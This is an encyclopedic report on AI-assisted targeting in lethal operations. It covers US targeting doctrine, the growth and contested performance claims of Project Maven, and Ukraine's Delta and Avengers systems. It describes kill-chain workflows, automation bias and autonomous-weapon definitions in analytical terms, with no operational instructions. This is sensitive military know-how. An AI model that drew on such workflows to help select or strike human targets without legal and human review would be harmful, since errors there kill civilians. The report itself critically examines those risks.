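# AI-assisted targeting and algorithmic target recommendation in lethal operations

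## How a target is chosen and where software enters

AI-assisted targeting is the use of software to find, identify and rank people, vehicles and buildings for military attack, while a human decides whether to strike. Armed forces collect more images, intercepted calls and sensor readings than their analysts can go through, so many use machine learning (programs that pick up patterns from large sets of examples) to sort this material and propose targets. The best-known systems are the American Maven Smart System, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Ukraine's Delta. All of them are used within a targeting procedure that predates them, and most disputes about them concern one step of that procedure.

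The United States has published its version of that procedure in unusual detail. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander is considering for possible action, so something can be a target before anyone has decided to attack it. The word covers people and organizations as well as buildings and equipment. Allies use much the same vocabulary. The Australian Defence Force's *ADDP 3.14 Targeting* (2022) renamed its main categories to match allied doctrine. NATO's *AJP-3.9* includes any area, structure, object, person or group in its definition, which is so broad that the United States entered a formal reservation.

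### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the repeated military process of setting aims, developing and approving targets, choosing weapons, striking and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six phases, parts of which can run at the same time:

1. The commander sets objectives, priorities and limits, and decides who may approve targets.
2. Staff develop targets. They study the enemy as a set of systems, such as air defense or fuel supply, pick out the parts that matter and build a file on each candidate.
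3. Specialists match weapons or other means to the target's weak points and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves, changes or rejects a ranked list, and planners assign aircraft, guns and crews to it.
5. Units plan their missions in detail and carry them out.
6. Staff assess the damage and recommend whether to strike again.

Most of the approval steps fall in phase 2. That phase begins with target nomination, the proposal of a person, object or place for attack. An analyst opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, images, coordinates and legal notes on the target. Once the folder meets a set standard, the target moves to a list of candidates.

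The next step is target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a nominated target is accurate and current. In US practice, intelligence agencies do the vetting, and it is optional. A commander requests it when staff run a high risk of misidentifying an object, or when both civilians and soldiers may be using it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. An unfavorable result does not bind the commander.

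In a separate step called validation, a board or similar body confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set when troops may use force. Valid targets go onto a joint target list, or onto a restricted list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Each command then puts forward the targets from these lists that it wants struck in a given period (doctrine calls this "nomination" too), and the overall commander approves the ranked list. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

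Three legal rules govern targeting. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution in attack requires those who plan or decide on a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians.

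All three depend on the file being accurate. On February 28, 2026, cruise missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 165 people. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a preliminary US inquiry found American forces likely responsible. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled the building as part of a naval base, although the school had been fenced off from the base about a decade earlier, and officers reportedly drew up coordinates without checking newer imagery. Just Security places the failure in phase 2 and adds that a lawyer reviewing the same outdated label would not have caught it. Investigators have examined whether an AI tool passed the error along, but officials consider that unlikely.

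### Deliberate and dynamic targets

Deliberate targeting applies when staff have time to put a target into a plan, either for a set hour or "on call" for when it appears. Dynamic targeting applies to targets that staff find, or that become available, too late for the plan, usually within the current 24 hours. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating the two with fixed and mobile targets. A plan can include most mobile targets, and staff can learn that a fixed target such as a building matters only an hour before a strike.

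Deliberate targeting is slow. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a 72-hour process from a commander's guidance to the first aircraft of the resulting air plan. Developing and nominating targets takes about 24 hours, choosing weapons and aircraft takes another 30, with some overlap, and writing the orders takes six. Much of the coordination has been done with spreadsheets and slides that different headquarters struggle to keep consistent.

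Dynamic targeting does the same work in whatever time is left. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general standard of diligence but accept less documentation, so long as it meets the operational and legal requirements for a strike. Officers follow the kill chain, the steps from detecting one target to striking it and checking the effect: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Planned targets go through these steps too, but mainly to confirm decisions people have already made.

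### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes or ranks options while a human makes the decision. Armies have used simple ones for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same figures. For the newer kind, built on machine learning, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions:

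- **Ingest:** take in data of many kinds and link it in one store that stays up to date.
- **Generate:** draw from that store the information each user needs, such as likely threats and the units best placed to engage them.
- **Enable:** let users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
- **Automate:** carry out routine steps that follow a decision, such as formatting and sending orders.
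- **Share:** give other authorized users the same picture.
- **Interface:** exchange data directly with existing military systems, so that nobody has to retype it.

Only the second of these produces anything like a recommendation. The rest is data handling, which accounts for much of the time saved. In both processes that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied, ammunition resupply and air planning, the main obstacle was getting data that individual units kept in their own files, which was harder than writing the software.

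An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. This definition is close to the one in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service (2026) points out that the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than by how advanced the technology is, and that international forums have no agreed definition. A semi-autonomous weapon falls between the two and may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* observes that it is unclear how much latitude a "group" gives the machine. The wording may change, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according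 to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

The same image-recognition model could therefore be decision support when it marks a truck on an officer's screen, or part of an autonomous weapon when it steers a drone into a truck it selected. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, drew the line between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain" in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. In a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for lawful use. Neither statement specifies how much thought the human must give to a recommendation. Nadibaidze and colleagues are therefore wary of the word "support", which assumes that the software strengthens human judgment when it may sometimes displace it.

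### One truck, step by step

In this hypothetical example, the commander has already made the first choice by making the enemy's ammunition supply a high priority, so trucks behind the front are now worth looking for.

In the **find** stage, a drone photographs farmland. A detection model scans the images and draws a box around a shape under some trees, labeling it "truck" with a score of 0.81. Someone has set the decision threshold at 0.7, so the model marks only shapes that score above that. A lower threshold would catch more trucks but also mislabel more sheds and tractors as trucks. An analyst looks at the image and decides whether to examine it further.

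In the fix stage, data-fusion software links records that seem to concern the same object. It links the picture of the truck to a radar track from the night before and a radio signal near the road, and reports that the truck came from an ammunition depot. A second model scores the chance that the truck belongs to a supply unit. The analyst must then make what US doctrine calls a positive identification. This is probably the hardest human task in the chain, because the radar track may belong to a different truck and no camera can show what is under the tarpaulin.

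In the **track** stage, software follows the truck from frame to frame as it drives off through a village. The software loses it behind a row of houses and picks up a truck on the far side. An operator has to judge whether it is the same truck. If it isn't, the search goes back a step.

**Target.** The software ranks the truck fourth among 30 candidates, checks its position against the no-strike list and pairs it with a guided rocket already in range. It may also help calculate expected civilian harm. People validate the target, a military lawyer advises, and a commander with the right authority approves or refuses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out making this decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

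In the **engage** step, the software turns the approved decision into a formatted order and sends it to the rocket battery. Maven Smart System already automates this for US Army artillery. The crew then fires. If someone learns before the launch that the truck is carrying flour to a bakery, the law requires them to call off the attack.

**Assess.** A program compares images from before and after the strike and marks the truck as destroyed. An analyst checks the result and recommends whether to fire again.

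The commander sees the truck as a record of its type, score, place of origin and position. Even a commander who reviews that record carefully can be wrong if the fusion software combined data from two different vehicles at the second step. The assessment after the strike may not reveal the mistake, because a burned-out flour truck and a burned-out ammunition truck can look alike from above. The same problems arise when the target is a person, especially in signature strikes, where the attackers do not know who the person is and rely on a pattern of behavior.

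Time pressure worsens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, describes an analyst who has three minutes to review the evidence on a man whom an algorithm has rated seven out of ten for enemy membership. The analyst cannot read the dialect of an intercepted message, skims some machine-translated posts, skips the rest and confirms the rating. Airwars wrote the story to make a case, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it does show how automation bias could enter a procedure that looks complete on paper.

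### From Igloo White to the network

The US Air Force tried much of this on real trucks during the Vietnam War. In 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, disappointed with the bombing of North Vietnam, took up a proposal by university scientists for a barrier of mines and sensors. Part of it was to cover the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads through Laos that supplied North Vietnam's forces in the south. That part survived as Igloo White, which began operating in late 1967.

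According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the system had some 20,000 sensors, mostly microphones and ground-vibration detectors that aircraft dropped along the trail. Other aircraft relayed the signals to a center in Thailand, where two IBM computers stored maps of the trail and the position of every sensor. Analysts worked out a convoy's speed and direction, and strike aircraft could sometimes arrive within five minutes. The center's staff also used photographs and other intelligence. According to a U.S. Air Force history (2020) of operations in Laos in 1970 and 1971, they nominated targets to the headquarters in Saigon every day and predicted truck traffic.

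Wind, thunder and frogs set off false alarms. North Vietnamese troops deliberately caused more by herding animals along the roads and leaving buckets of urine in the trees, since some sensors reacted to traces of sweat and urine. Even a true alarm showed only the general zone of a target, so aircraft covered the zone with area weapons.

The Air Force reported 6,000 trucks destroyed or damaged in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in 1970–71. Senate staff wrote in 1971 that most US officials discounted these figures by about 30 percent, and that the latest total exceeded the number of trucks the embassy believed to be in all of North Vietnam. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency discounted pilots' claims by 75 percent, which would cut 20,000 to 5,000. That discount was arbitrary too, and the Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched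 the number of trucks North Vietnam imported. The published totals do not separate the trucks found by the Igloo White system from those that aircrews found themselves, so even a correct total would not show how much the system contributed.

After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq's mobile missile launchers could fire and drive off before a strike arrived, American planners set out to cut the time between detecting a target and attacking it. In 1998, Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka popularized network-centric warfare, the idea that forces with sensors, commanders and weapons linked in one network will share a picture of the battlefield and act on it faster than the enemy. Doctrine also shifted toward faster attacks. The U.S. Army's *Targeting* set out joint procedures for rapid attacks on time-critical targets, and an earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication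 3-60* added dynamic targeting to its main chapter on the targeting process.

The length of the deliberate targeting cycle hardly changed. The 72-hour cycle dates from the Vietnam War, and one of the CSET authors saw it frustrate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Networks also delivered more data than people could read. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts, a gap that machine learning seemed able to fill.

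### What outsiders can know

It is hard to establish from outside how well the software performs. Governments publish contracts, budgets and some user accounts, which show what they bought and what they hope it will do. Tests can measure a model's errors, but battlefield conditions will differ from test conditions. Leaked files contain real internal figures, but only those the leaker could reach, and they are often years old. Officers who talk to journalists describe actual practice, usually anonymously and from the viewpoint of a single post. Experiments can isolate how people respond to a machine's advice, although the volunteers know that their decisions won't kill anyone.

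Strike counts have the same weakness as the truck totals from Laos. A rise may come from the software, or from more aircraft and looser rules. Casualty records can establish who died and where, but the commander's reason for choosing that building remains classified. Legal argument clarifies what attackers owe to civilians but relies on other sources for the facts.

Secrecy limits what even well-placed researchers can learn. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who had direct access to Maven Smart System, acknowledge that classification restricts what they know about systems now in use. Nadibaidze and colleagues, without privileged access, found it difficult to determine what part such software played in any particular use of force. The rules are also only partly public. The U.S. Air Force lists the instruction on approving the most sensitive targets as a classified publication. Some of this secrecy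 protects officials from embarrassment, but some has a military purpose, because an enemy who knows which signals a system looks for can hide or fake them, as the North Vietnamese did with their buckets.

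## Program records and user studies of Project Maven

Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind Maven Smart System, started as a way to analyze drone video. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, created it on April 26, 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He wanted a team to label images, buy or build software that could detect and classify objects in video from the campaign against Islamic State, and integrate that software into existing military systems in 90-day rounds. The memo concerns intelligence analysis and contains nothing about choosing targets or weapons.

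The team had six members at first, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, led the search for uses of AI. He said in a July 2017 article from what is now the Department of War that the first models would look for 38 classes of object. The models reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book *Project Maven* (2026) draws on more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, follows Manson's account and adds that the number of American strikes that relied on Maven's algorithms is still classified. The Bulletin reported strong praise from early users, but people may well praise a tool that spares them hours of video without knowing how often it is wrong.

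Google was an early technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested against working on AI for targeting. Shabibi writes that Palantir, a data-analysis company, then "stepped in", but *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a CSET study based on contract records and interviews, describes a less direct succession. A contractor called ECS Federal ran the program's network of suppliers and added or dropped companies as needs changed. Palantir joined as a subcontractor to ECS Federal and later won a direct contract as the main supplier of the screens and workflow software. Probasco confirmed 21 participating companies from spending data, and some of her interviewees put the number as high as 70.

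Maven's purpose also changed, as software for spotting objects became part of a system for attacking them. The Army had first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with the team, but Cukor wanted to connect intelligence with operations. He found partners in the XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters for forces that deploy at short notice. They were its commander, General Michael Kurilla, and an artillery officer, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan. Money meant for intelligence analysis went to the corps's artillery instead, which caused friction with the intelligence community.

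### What a user does in Maven Smart System

The fullest public description comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who demonstrated the system at a Palantir conference in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, both reported on it. Together with Probasco's account of the corps's version, their reports give this sequence:

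1. Data arrives from radar, satellites, drones, intercepted communications and other sources. Each user sees only what their role and security clearance allow.
2. The software combines the data on one map. Image-recognition models mark objects for analysts to examine, and users switch kinds of data on and off. Stanley said that decision-makers previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems.
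3. The user selects an object. In the demonstration this took three mouse clicks, which turned it into a "detection" and moved it into a workflow, the digital queue in which staff can nominate it as a target.
4. The software proposes ways to attack, including the unit best placed to do it, the munition and the direction of approach. The user compares the options and picks one.
5. The request goes up the chain of command through the same workflow, where the officer with the right authority approves or refuses it.
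6. The approved order goes to the firing unit. After the strike, analysts examine the damage and store their assessment in the system.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Maven in its early years, said the system takes in 170 sources of information. He was speaking at a panel published by the Council on Foreign Relations as *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. He said a three-star commander usually decides whether to hit a nominated target, and that for a dynamic target, the decision can come less than ten minutes after nomination.

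Shanahan also said it was "a fair question" how much of the system is AI and how much is ordinary data fusion. Object detection is still central to the system, which added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024. But much of the time saved may come from data handling, as in other decision-support systems.

Stanley devoted far more of his demonstration to speed than to approval. He passed over the human choice by saying "Once you have that decision", and neither DefenseScoop nor Klare mentions him demonstrating vetting, legal advice or the estimate of civilian harm. These omissions don't show that the military skips those steps. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and did not cover everything the system does. The video is good evidence of what the buttons do, but not of how carefully officers use them during a war.

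### The XVIII Airborne Corps experiments

The corps first tried the system in August 2020. The test went badly, and O'Callaghan later described it only as showing "the art of the possible", according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Some soldiers thought the software didn't work. The corps kept trying it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, and developers changed the software between exercises in 90-day cycles. Each exercise began with simulations and could end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, taught them to use the system and noted what frustrated them.

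The early exercises had a narrow aim. Brigadier General John Cogbill, a deputy commander of the corps, told MeriTalk (2024) that the corps wanted to run machine learning on surveillance data, identify possible targets and send them digitally to a unit that could fire. The other services joined later exercises. They connected their own software to the system in October 2021, and Space Force operations joined in February 2023. Probasco considers direct access to satellite images one of the largest gains, because the Army staffs that coordinate artillery previously had no easy way to get them.

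Cogbill said in a C4ISRNet report that by 2024 a target could go through the digital handover in under a minute. That time covers only passing the target from one part of the chain to another. It excludes the hours or days analysts may have spent identifying it, and a faster handover gives them no extra evidence.

### Twenty people against two thousand

Probasco's 2024 study contains the best-known claim about Maven. With roughly 20 people, she writes, the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people and which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history. Army Times, in *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, and other outlets repeated the comparison.

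Probasco cites no source for either number and does not define "performance", which could mean targets handled per day, minutes from detection to firing, or a mix of the two. A measure that did not count mistaken targets would favor whichever team checked its targets less.

The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of work either. Probasco counts 20 people "in its targeting cell", but writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, which suggests that the larger number includes support from outside the cell. The smaller number seems to exclude company engineers, software developers, people who labeled training images and the agencies that supplied satellite data. The drop in headcount therefore probably reflects both work that is no longer done and work that moved to offices outside the count.

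The corps also had an easier setting, since it worked in exercises, while the 2003 cell worked in a war against an enemy who hid and moved among civilians. The corps concentrated on artillery and missiles, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the planning of air attacks "significantly more complex". If the 2003 cell mainly directed aircraft, the different work explains part of the difference in staff size.

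The claim also became stronger when it was repeated. In 2024, Probasco compared the results of two teams. In their 2026 paper, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022 and write that 20 people did work that "had required" 2,000. That wording implies that the earlier team needed all 2,000 people, which the 2024 study did not establish. The researchers began their interviews only in June 2023 and attended one development exercise that month, so if the date is right, they did not see the performance they describe.

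The corps gave the researchers data from the system under a formal agreement with CSET and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, so the hundredfold saving may rest on careful internal measurements. A small team with linked data could also quite plausibly do work that once took a large staff with telephones and separate databases. But outsiders cannot recalculate the figure, and it is better read as an illustration from the program's partners than as a measured effect.

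Army leaders have since set a larger goal of 1,000 "high-quality" decisions an hour, counting both the targets that staff choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 did this alone, it would have 72 seconds of human work for each decision, and an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would have to share that time whenever all three reviewed a target. The Army may intend to spread the work over many more people or to dismiss most candidates quickly. Probasco reports the goal as a hope, and the corps has not shown that it can meet it.

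### Errors in exercises and in combat

Soldiers in the exercises noticed that the algorithms performed worse when the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve them. At other times, operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. Probasco regards this as justified skepticism, and it shows that experienced users don't accept everything on the screen. But they were reacting to a visible decline. A single wrong detection that looks plausible comes with no such warning, so their reports can't show how many of these they missed.

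Kurilla judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, which encouraged developers to fix what slowed soldiers down. A company called MORSE tested the software continuously, so the program must have accuracy figures. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed Maven's contract management in 2022 and the cybersecurity of its development network in 2023. Probasco writes that both reviews largely supported the team's approach, but those subjects have little bearing on whether the software identified targets correctly.

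Calculating an error rate in combat would require knowing how many objects the software marked, how many of those analysts rejected, which ones commanders approved, and what each struck object turned out to be. Maven's workflow and stored damage assessments should contain much of this information. The Pentagon could probably calculate part of the rate from it, but has not published one. Even complete records would omit real targets that the software missed and mistakes that the damage assessments did not catch.

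Sponsors and satisfied users are the people most willing to talk. Probasco, who has had better access than almost any other outside researcher, told DefenseScoop that Maven is growing "because people like it". In her 2024 study, she set out to explain how the military had built the system quickly, and she deliberately left out details of its use in operations. The study has strong evidence on contracts, organization and soldiers' habits, but it was not designed to identify people the software had wrongly marked.

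### Users, money and official status

The name "Maven" has covered two related programs since about 2022, when the Pentagon began dividing the work among several offices. One part went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images, and became a program of record in 2023, as Defense Daily reported. A program of record has its own line in the defense budget and a place in the five-year spending plan. Maven Smart System, Palantir's map and workflow software, went to the Chief Digital and AI Office and was not a program of record at the time.

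Project Maven still grew. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, expected it to bring the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. In May 2025 officials raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Both figures limit what the government may order and don't show how much it has spent. By early 2026, all 11 combatant commands had licenses.

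User numbers rose even faster. NGA's director counted 20,000 active users in 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, gave figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and more than 100,000 for September 22, 2026. Mazol linked the latest growth to the war with Iran. Stanley credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in that war. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on October 1 the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorized staff at every level of the covered commands.

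*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the system now also serves logistics, readiness and budgeting, so the 100,000 users are not all choosing targets. NGA's count of "active users" and Mazol's count of people "using Maven" may be based on different definitions of a user, and neither official said how many users can nominate or approve a target. The numbers are good evidence that the military depends on the system more each year, but they don't show how much of its targeting has changed.

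NATO members took part in a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, and the alliance bought a version of Maven for its own operational command in 2025. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract in November 2026. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the deal's value at $300 million.

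On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. In his memo, he moved NGA's responsibilities for the system to the Chief Digital and AI Office and promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026), Probasco said that the system had spread without formal user training and that the new status should bring such training. She also worried that the added structure might stifle the quick changes that had made the system popular.

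Public information has since become scarcer. The responsible office is now called the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government language. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Pentagon spokespeople would not say in November who directs the Maven program, and that the office's website no longer listed anyone but its top two officials. An anonymous source told Vincent that the director appointed in August had already left.

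The Pentagon's plans go beyond maps and workflows. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 9, 2026 included Agent Network, a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to executing the kill chain. AI agents are programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. In his March memo, Feinberg made AI-enabled decision-making the center of a wider effort to connect all US sensors, weapons and commanders, and asked for a study of whether Maven should move into a single office for that effort.

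The former defense official who had criticized Stanley's video saw a risk in that move, telling DefenseScoop that a platform for sharing intelligence and one for commanding forces are "fundamentally different things". The official said Maven could in theory shift from proposing targets for human review to running the targeting itself. Neither the January strategy nor the March memo has come with published results on how often an agent's proposals would be wrong.

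## Accounts of Ukraine's targeting software

Ukraine's targeting software began with soldiers and volunteers who wanted their artillery to fire before the target had moved, whereas the Pentagon started Maven with an official memo. One Ukrainian program, GIS Arta, matches reported enemy positions to nearby guns. New America's *How Ukraine’s “Uber for Artillery” is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) traces it to a ballistic calculator that Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer and self-taught developer, wrote for gunners around 2013. The calculator became popular as a phone app, and the army began distributing it after Russia invaded Crimea in 2014.

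Gun crews mark themselves as available in GIS Arta. Target positions come from drones, observers with phones, satellite images and radars that trace enemy shells back to their source. When a user selects a target, the program highlights the batteries within range, taking account of the target's type and suitable ammunition. Several guns in different places can fire at the same target and move before the enemy fires back. This matching doesn't need machine learning, and it can't correct a wrong target position.

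Kropyva ("nettle") also dates from the fighting that began in 2014. *Artillery Paradox* credits it to Army SOS, a volunteer group that had been helping soldiers fly drones and found that using the drones' data was the bigger problem. The software runs on Android tablets, maps targets and calculates how gunners should correct their aim. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* cites a Ukrainian survey that ranked Kropyva among the three most-used combat systems. It exchanges data with Delta, although developers had not fully integrated the two.

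Delta began as a shared digital map built by Aerorozvidka, another volunteer group. Accounts date the first version to 2015 or 2016. *Ukraine’s Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report from the front (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), quotes the group's co-founder Yaroslav Honchar, who said that NATO paid for the work and that the army resisted it for years. Honchar, who is describing his own invention, also credits Delta with exposing weak points in the Russian columns near Kyiv in early 2022. But The Japan Times (2022) reported that military headquarters deployed Delta that August, in the south, when it had "barely been tested in battle". Perhaps Honchar's team used it informally in the capital first.

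Ukraine's Ministry of Defence took over Delta in 2023, and the wider defense sector formally adopted it in August 2024. A year later the minister ordered its use at every level of the forces, as the ministry announced in *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*.

### From drone video to confirmed hit

James Andreasen, a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American command that assists Ukraine, described Delta's handling of a target for the Modern War Institute in August 2026. His example ends before the shot, but his general remarks and journalists' reports supply the remaining steps:

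1. A reconnaissance drone streams video to Vezha, Delta's video module. An operator there watches about 30 feeds, chosen from a larger pool by unit and area.
2. Avengers, the ministry's image-recognition software, flags a probable vehicle in another crew's feed.
3. The operator looks at the picture and classifies the object as far as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer", perhaps only as "car" or "unknown". The operator then puts a marker on the Delta map with the coordinates, time, image and name or handle of whoever reported it.
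4. Other users add to the marker. The drone crew keeps watching, an analyst refines the identification, and an electronic warfare team may recognize a radio signal.
5. The commander responsible for that stretch of ground decides whether to attack and with which available weapon. Strike crews see the same marker, check whether they have the range and payload, and can message the observers to ask if the vehicle is still there.
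6. A crew flies an attack drone at the target. Tracking software can hold the aim in the last seconds if jamming weakens the link, but many experienced pilots steer by hand because they hit more often that way.
7. A surveillance drone films the result. The unit submits at least two videos, and analysts in Kyiv record the target as "hit" or "destroyed".

Méheut and Konovalova watched one engagement in which a red frame on a screen marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the coordinates, and three drones were in the air within minutes. The first drone missed. The officer sent the location and the video to two other units so that they could try, but the article does not give the outcome.

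People make the important judgments at the third and fifth steps, both of which take place near the front line. Much of what American doctrine divides among vetting, validation and approval consists here of an operator looking at a picture and a local commander making a decision. Neither account mentions a lawyer or an estimate of civilian harm, although Andreasen notes that higher commanders set restrictions in advance.

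The shared marker makes mistakes easier to correct because the original image stays attached and anyone can question the person who reported it. But if the label is wrong, every unit in the area receives it at once. Andreasen warns that weak identification or old coordinates can send "a technically successful drone to the wrong place".

### Detection, text analysis and training data

Avengers is the best-documented AI component. In *Smart weapons*, a release from about September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports that Avengers detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in Vezha's video and takes 2.2 seconds per item. An August release, *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, gives the figure as 70 percent of "all enemy targets", which would include infantry and anything no camera had filmed. The narrower wording is more believable. The figure resembles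 recall, the share of true cases that a system finds, and software could reach 70 percent while also mistaking many other objects for military equipment. The ministry gives no figure for these false alarms.

It is also unclear how much video Avengers covers. According to the August release, it processes more than 100,000 streams a month. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that Delta carries more than 75,000 streams a day. If both figures count streams in the same way, Avengers analyzes less than 5 percent of Delta's streams.

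Much less is public about the analysis of intercepts and written reports. Delta takes in radio intercepts, and an officer told Méheut and Konovalova that combining scattered sightings had once revealed a hidden artillery crew. The officer did not tell them whether AI made the connection. Around the end of 2024, developers told CSIS that they planned software to extract facts from text and turn them into objects on the map. By August 2026, the ministry's AI center had built SPECTR, an assistant that answers commanders' questions using data from Delta and other systems, and commanders were about to test it in planning attacks. In October, Channel 24's *Україна залучить ШІ до прогнозування ударів російських дронів* (2026) reported a plan to forecast Russian drone strikes with AI, possibly inside Delta. Ukraine also uses American software for this work, including Palantir's Gotham, which The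 Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes as looking for links among satellite images, sensor data, bank transactions and social media.

Outside developers can now train models on Ukrainian combat data in two places. Brave1, the government's defense technology agency, runs the Dataroom, which focuses on aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. More than 100 companies use it. The ministry's Avengers Labs holds five million annotated frames, mostly from Delta, showing tanks, artillery, air defenses, infantry and drones. Companies must apply, and the ministry excludes any with Russian owners or managers.

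This data will probably be used beyond decision-support systems. The ministry's release on Avengers Labs describes one common use as a drone that enters an assigned area, detects a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". *Smart weapons* states that a human operator makes the final decision on what to attack. The two statements are compatible only if the mission logic requires a human operator to approve the attack. Andreasen found that systems that search, select and attack on their own were still uncommon.

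### Official counts and strike times

The ministry publishes large numbers, and they count different things:

- In August 2024 a deputy minister said that Delta recorded 600,000 enemy objects a month, in Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukrainian military destroys 4 mln enemy objects worth $15 bln* (2024).
- In September 2024 Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of equipment a week, according to Ukrinform's *Thanks to AI, Ukrainian military detect 12,000 targets every week*.
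- For 2025 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported 819,737 video-confirmed hits, nearly 240,000 of them on soldiers.
- The monthly total rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, in the ministry's release on 6,600 targets a day.

Twelve thousand detections a week is more than 600,000 a year, so the count almost certainly includes the same vehicles many times. More misleadingly, Interfax-Ukraine reported in a headline that Delta had helped destroy four million objects, while CSIS gives four million as the number that soldiers had reviewed for planning. If four million objects worth $15 billion had been destroyed, their average value would have been only $3,750.

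The hit counts rest on firmer evidence, since each hit needs video. They include shelters and intercepted drones as well as soldiers and vehicles. Some of the growth may come from better reporting, because early in 2026 the ministry replaced paper forms with a Delta module called Mission Control. Participation figures don't show whether it did. In 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister, told the BBC that 90 to 95 percent of fighting units took part in the scheme that collects the videos. According to DroneXL (2025), he told the Guardian later that year that 400 drone units took part, up from 95 in August. He may have been counting different kinds of unit.

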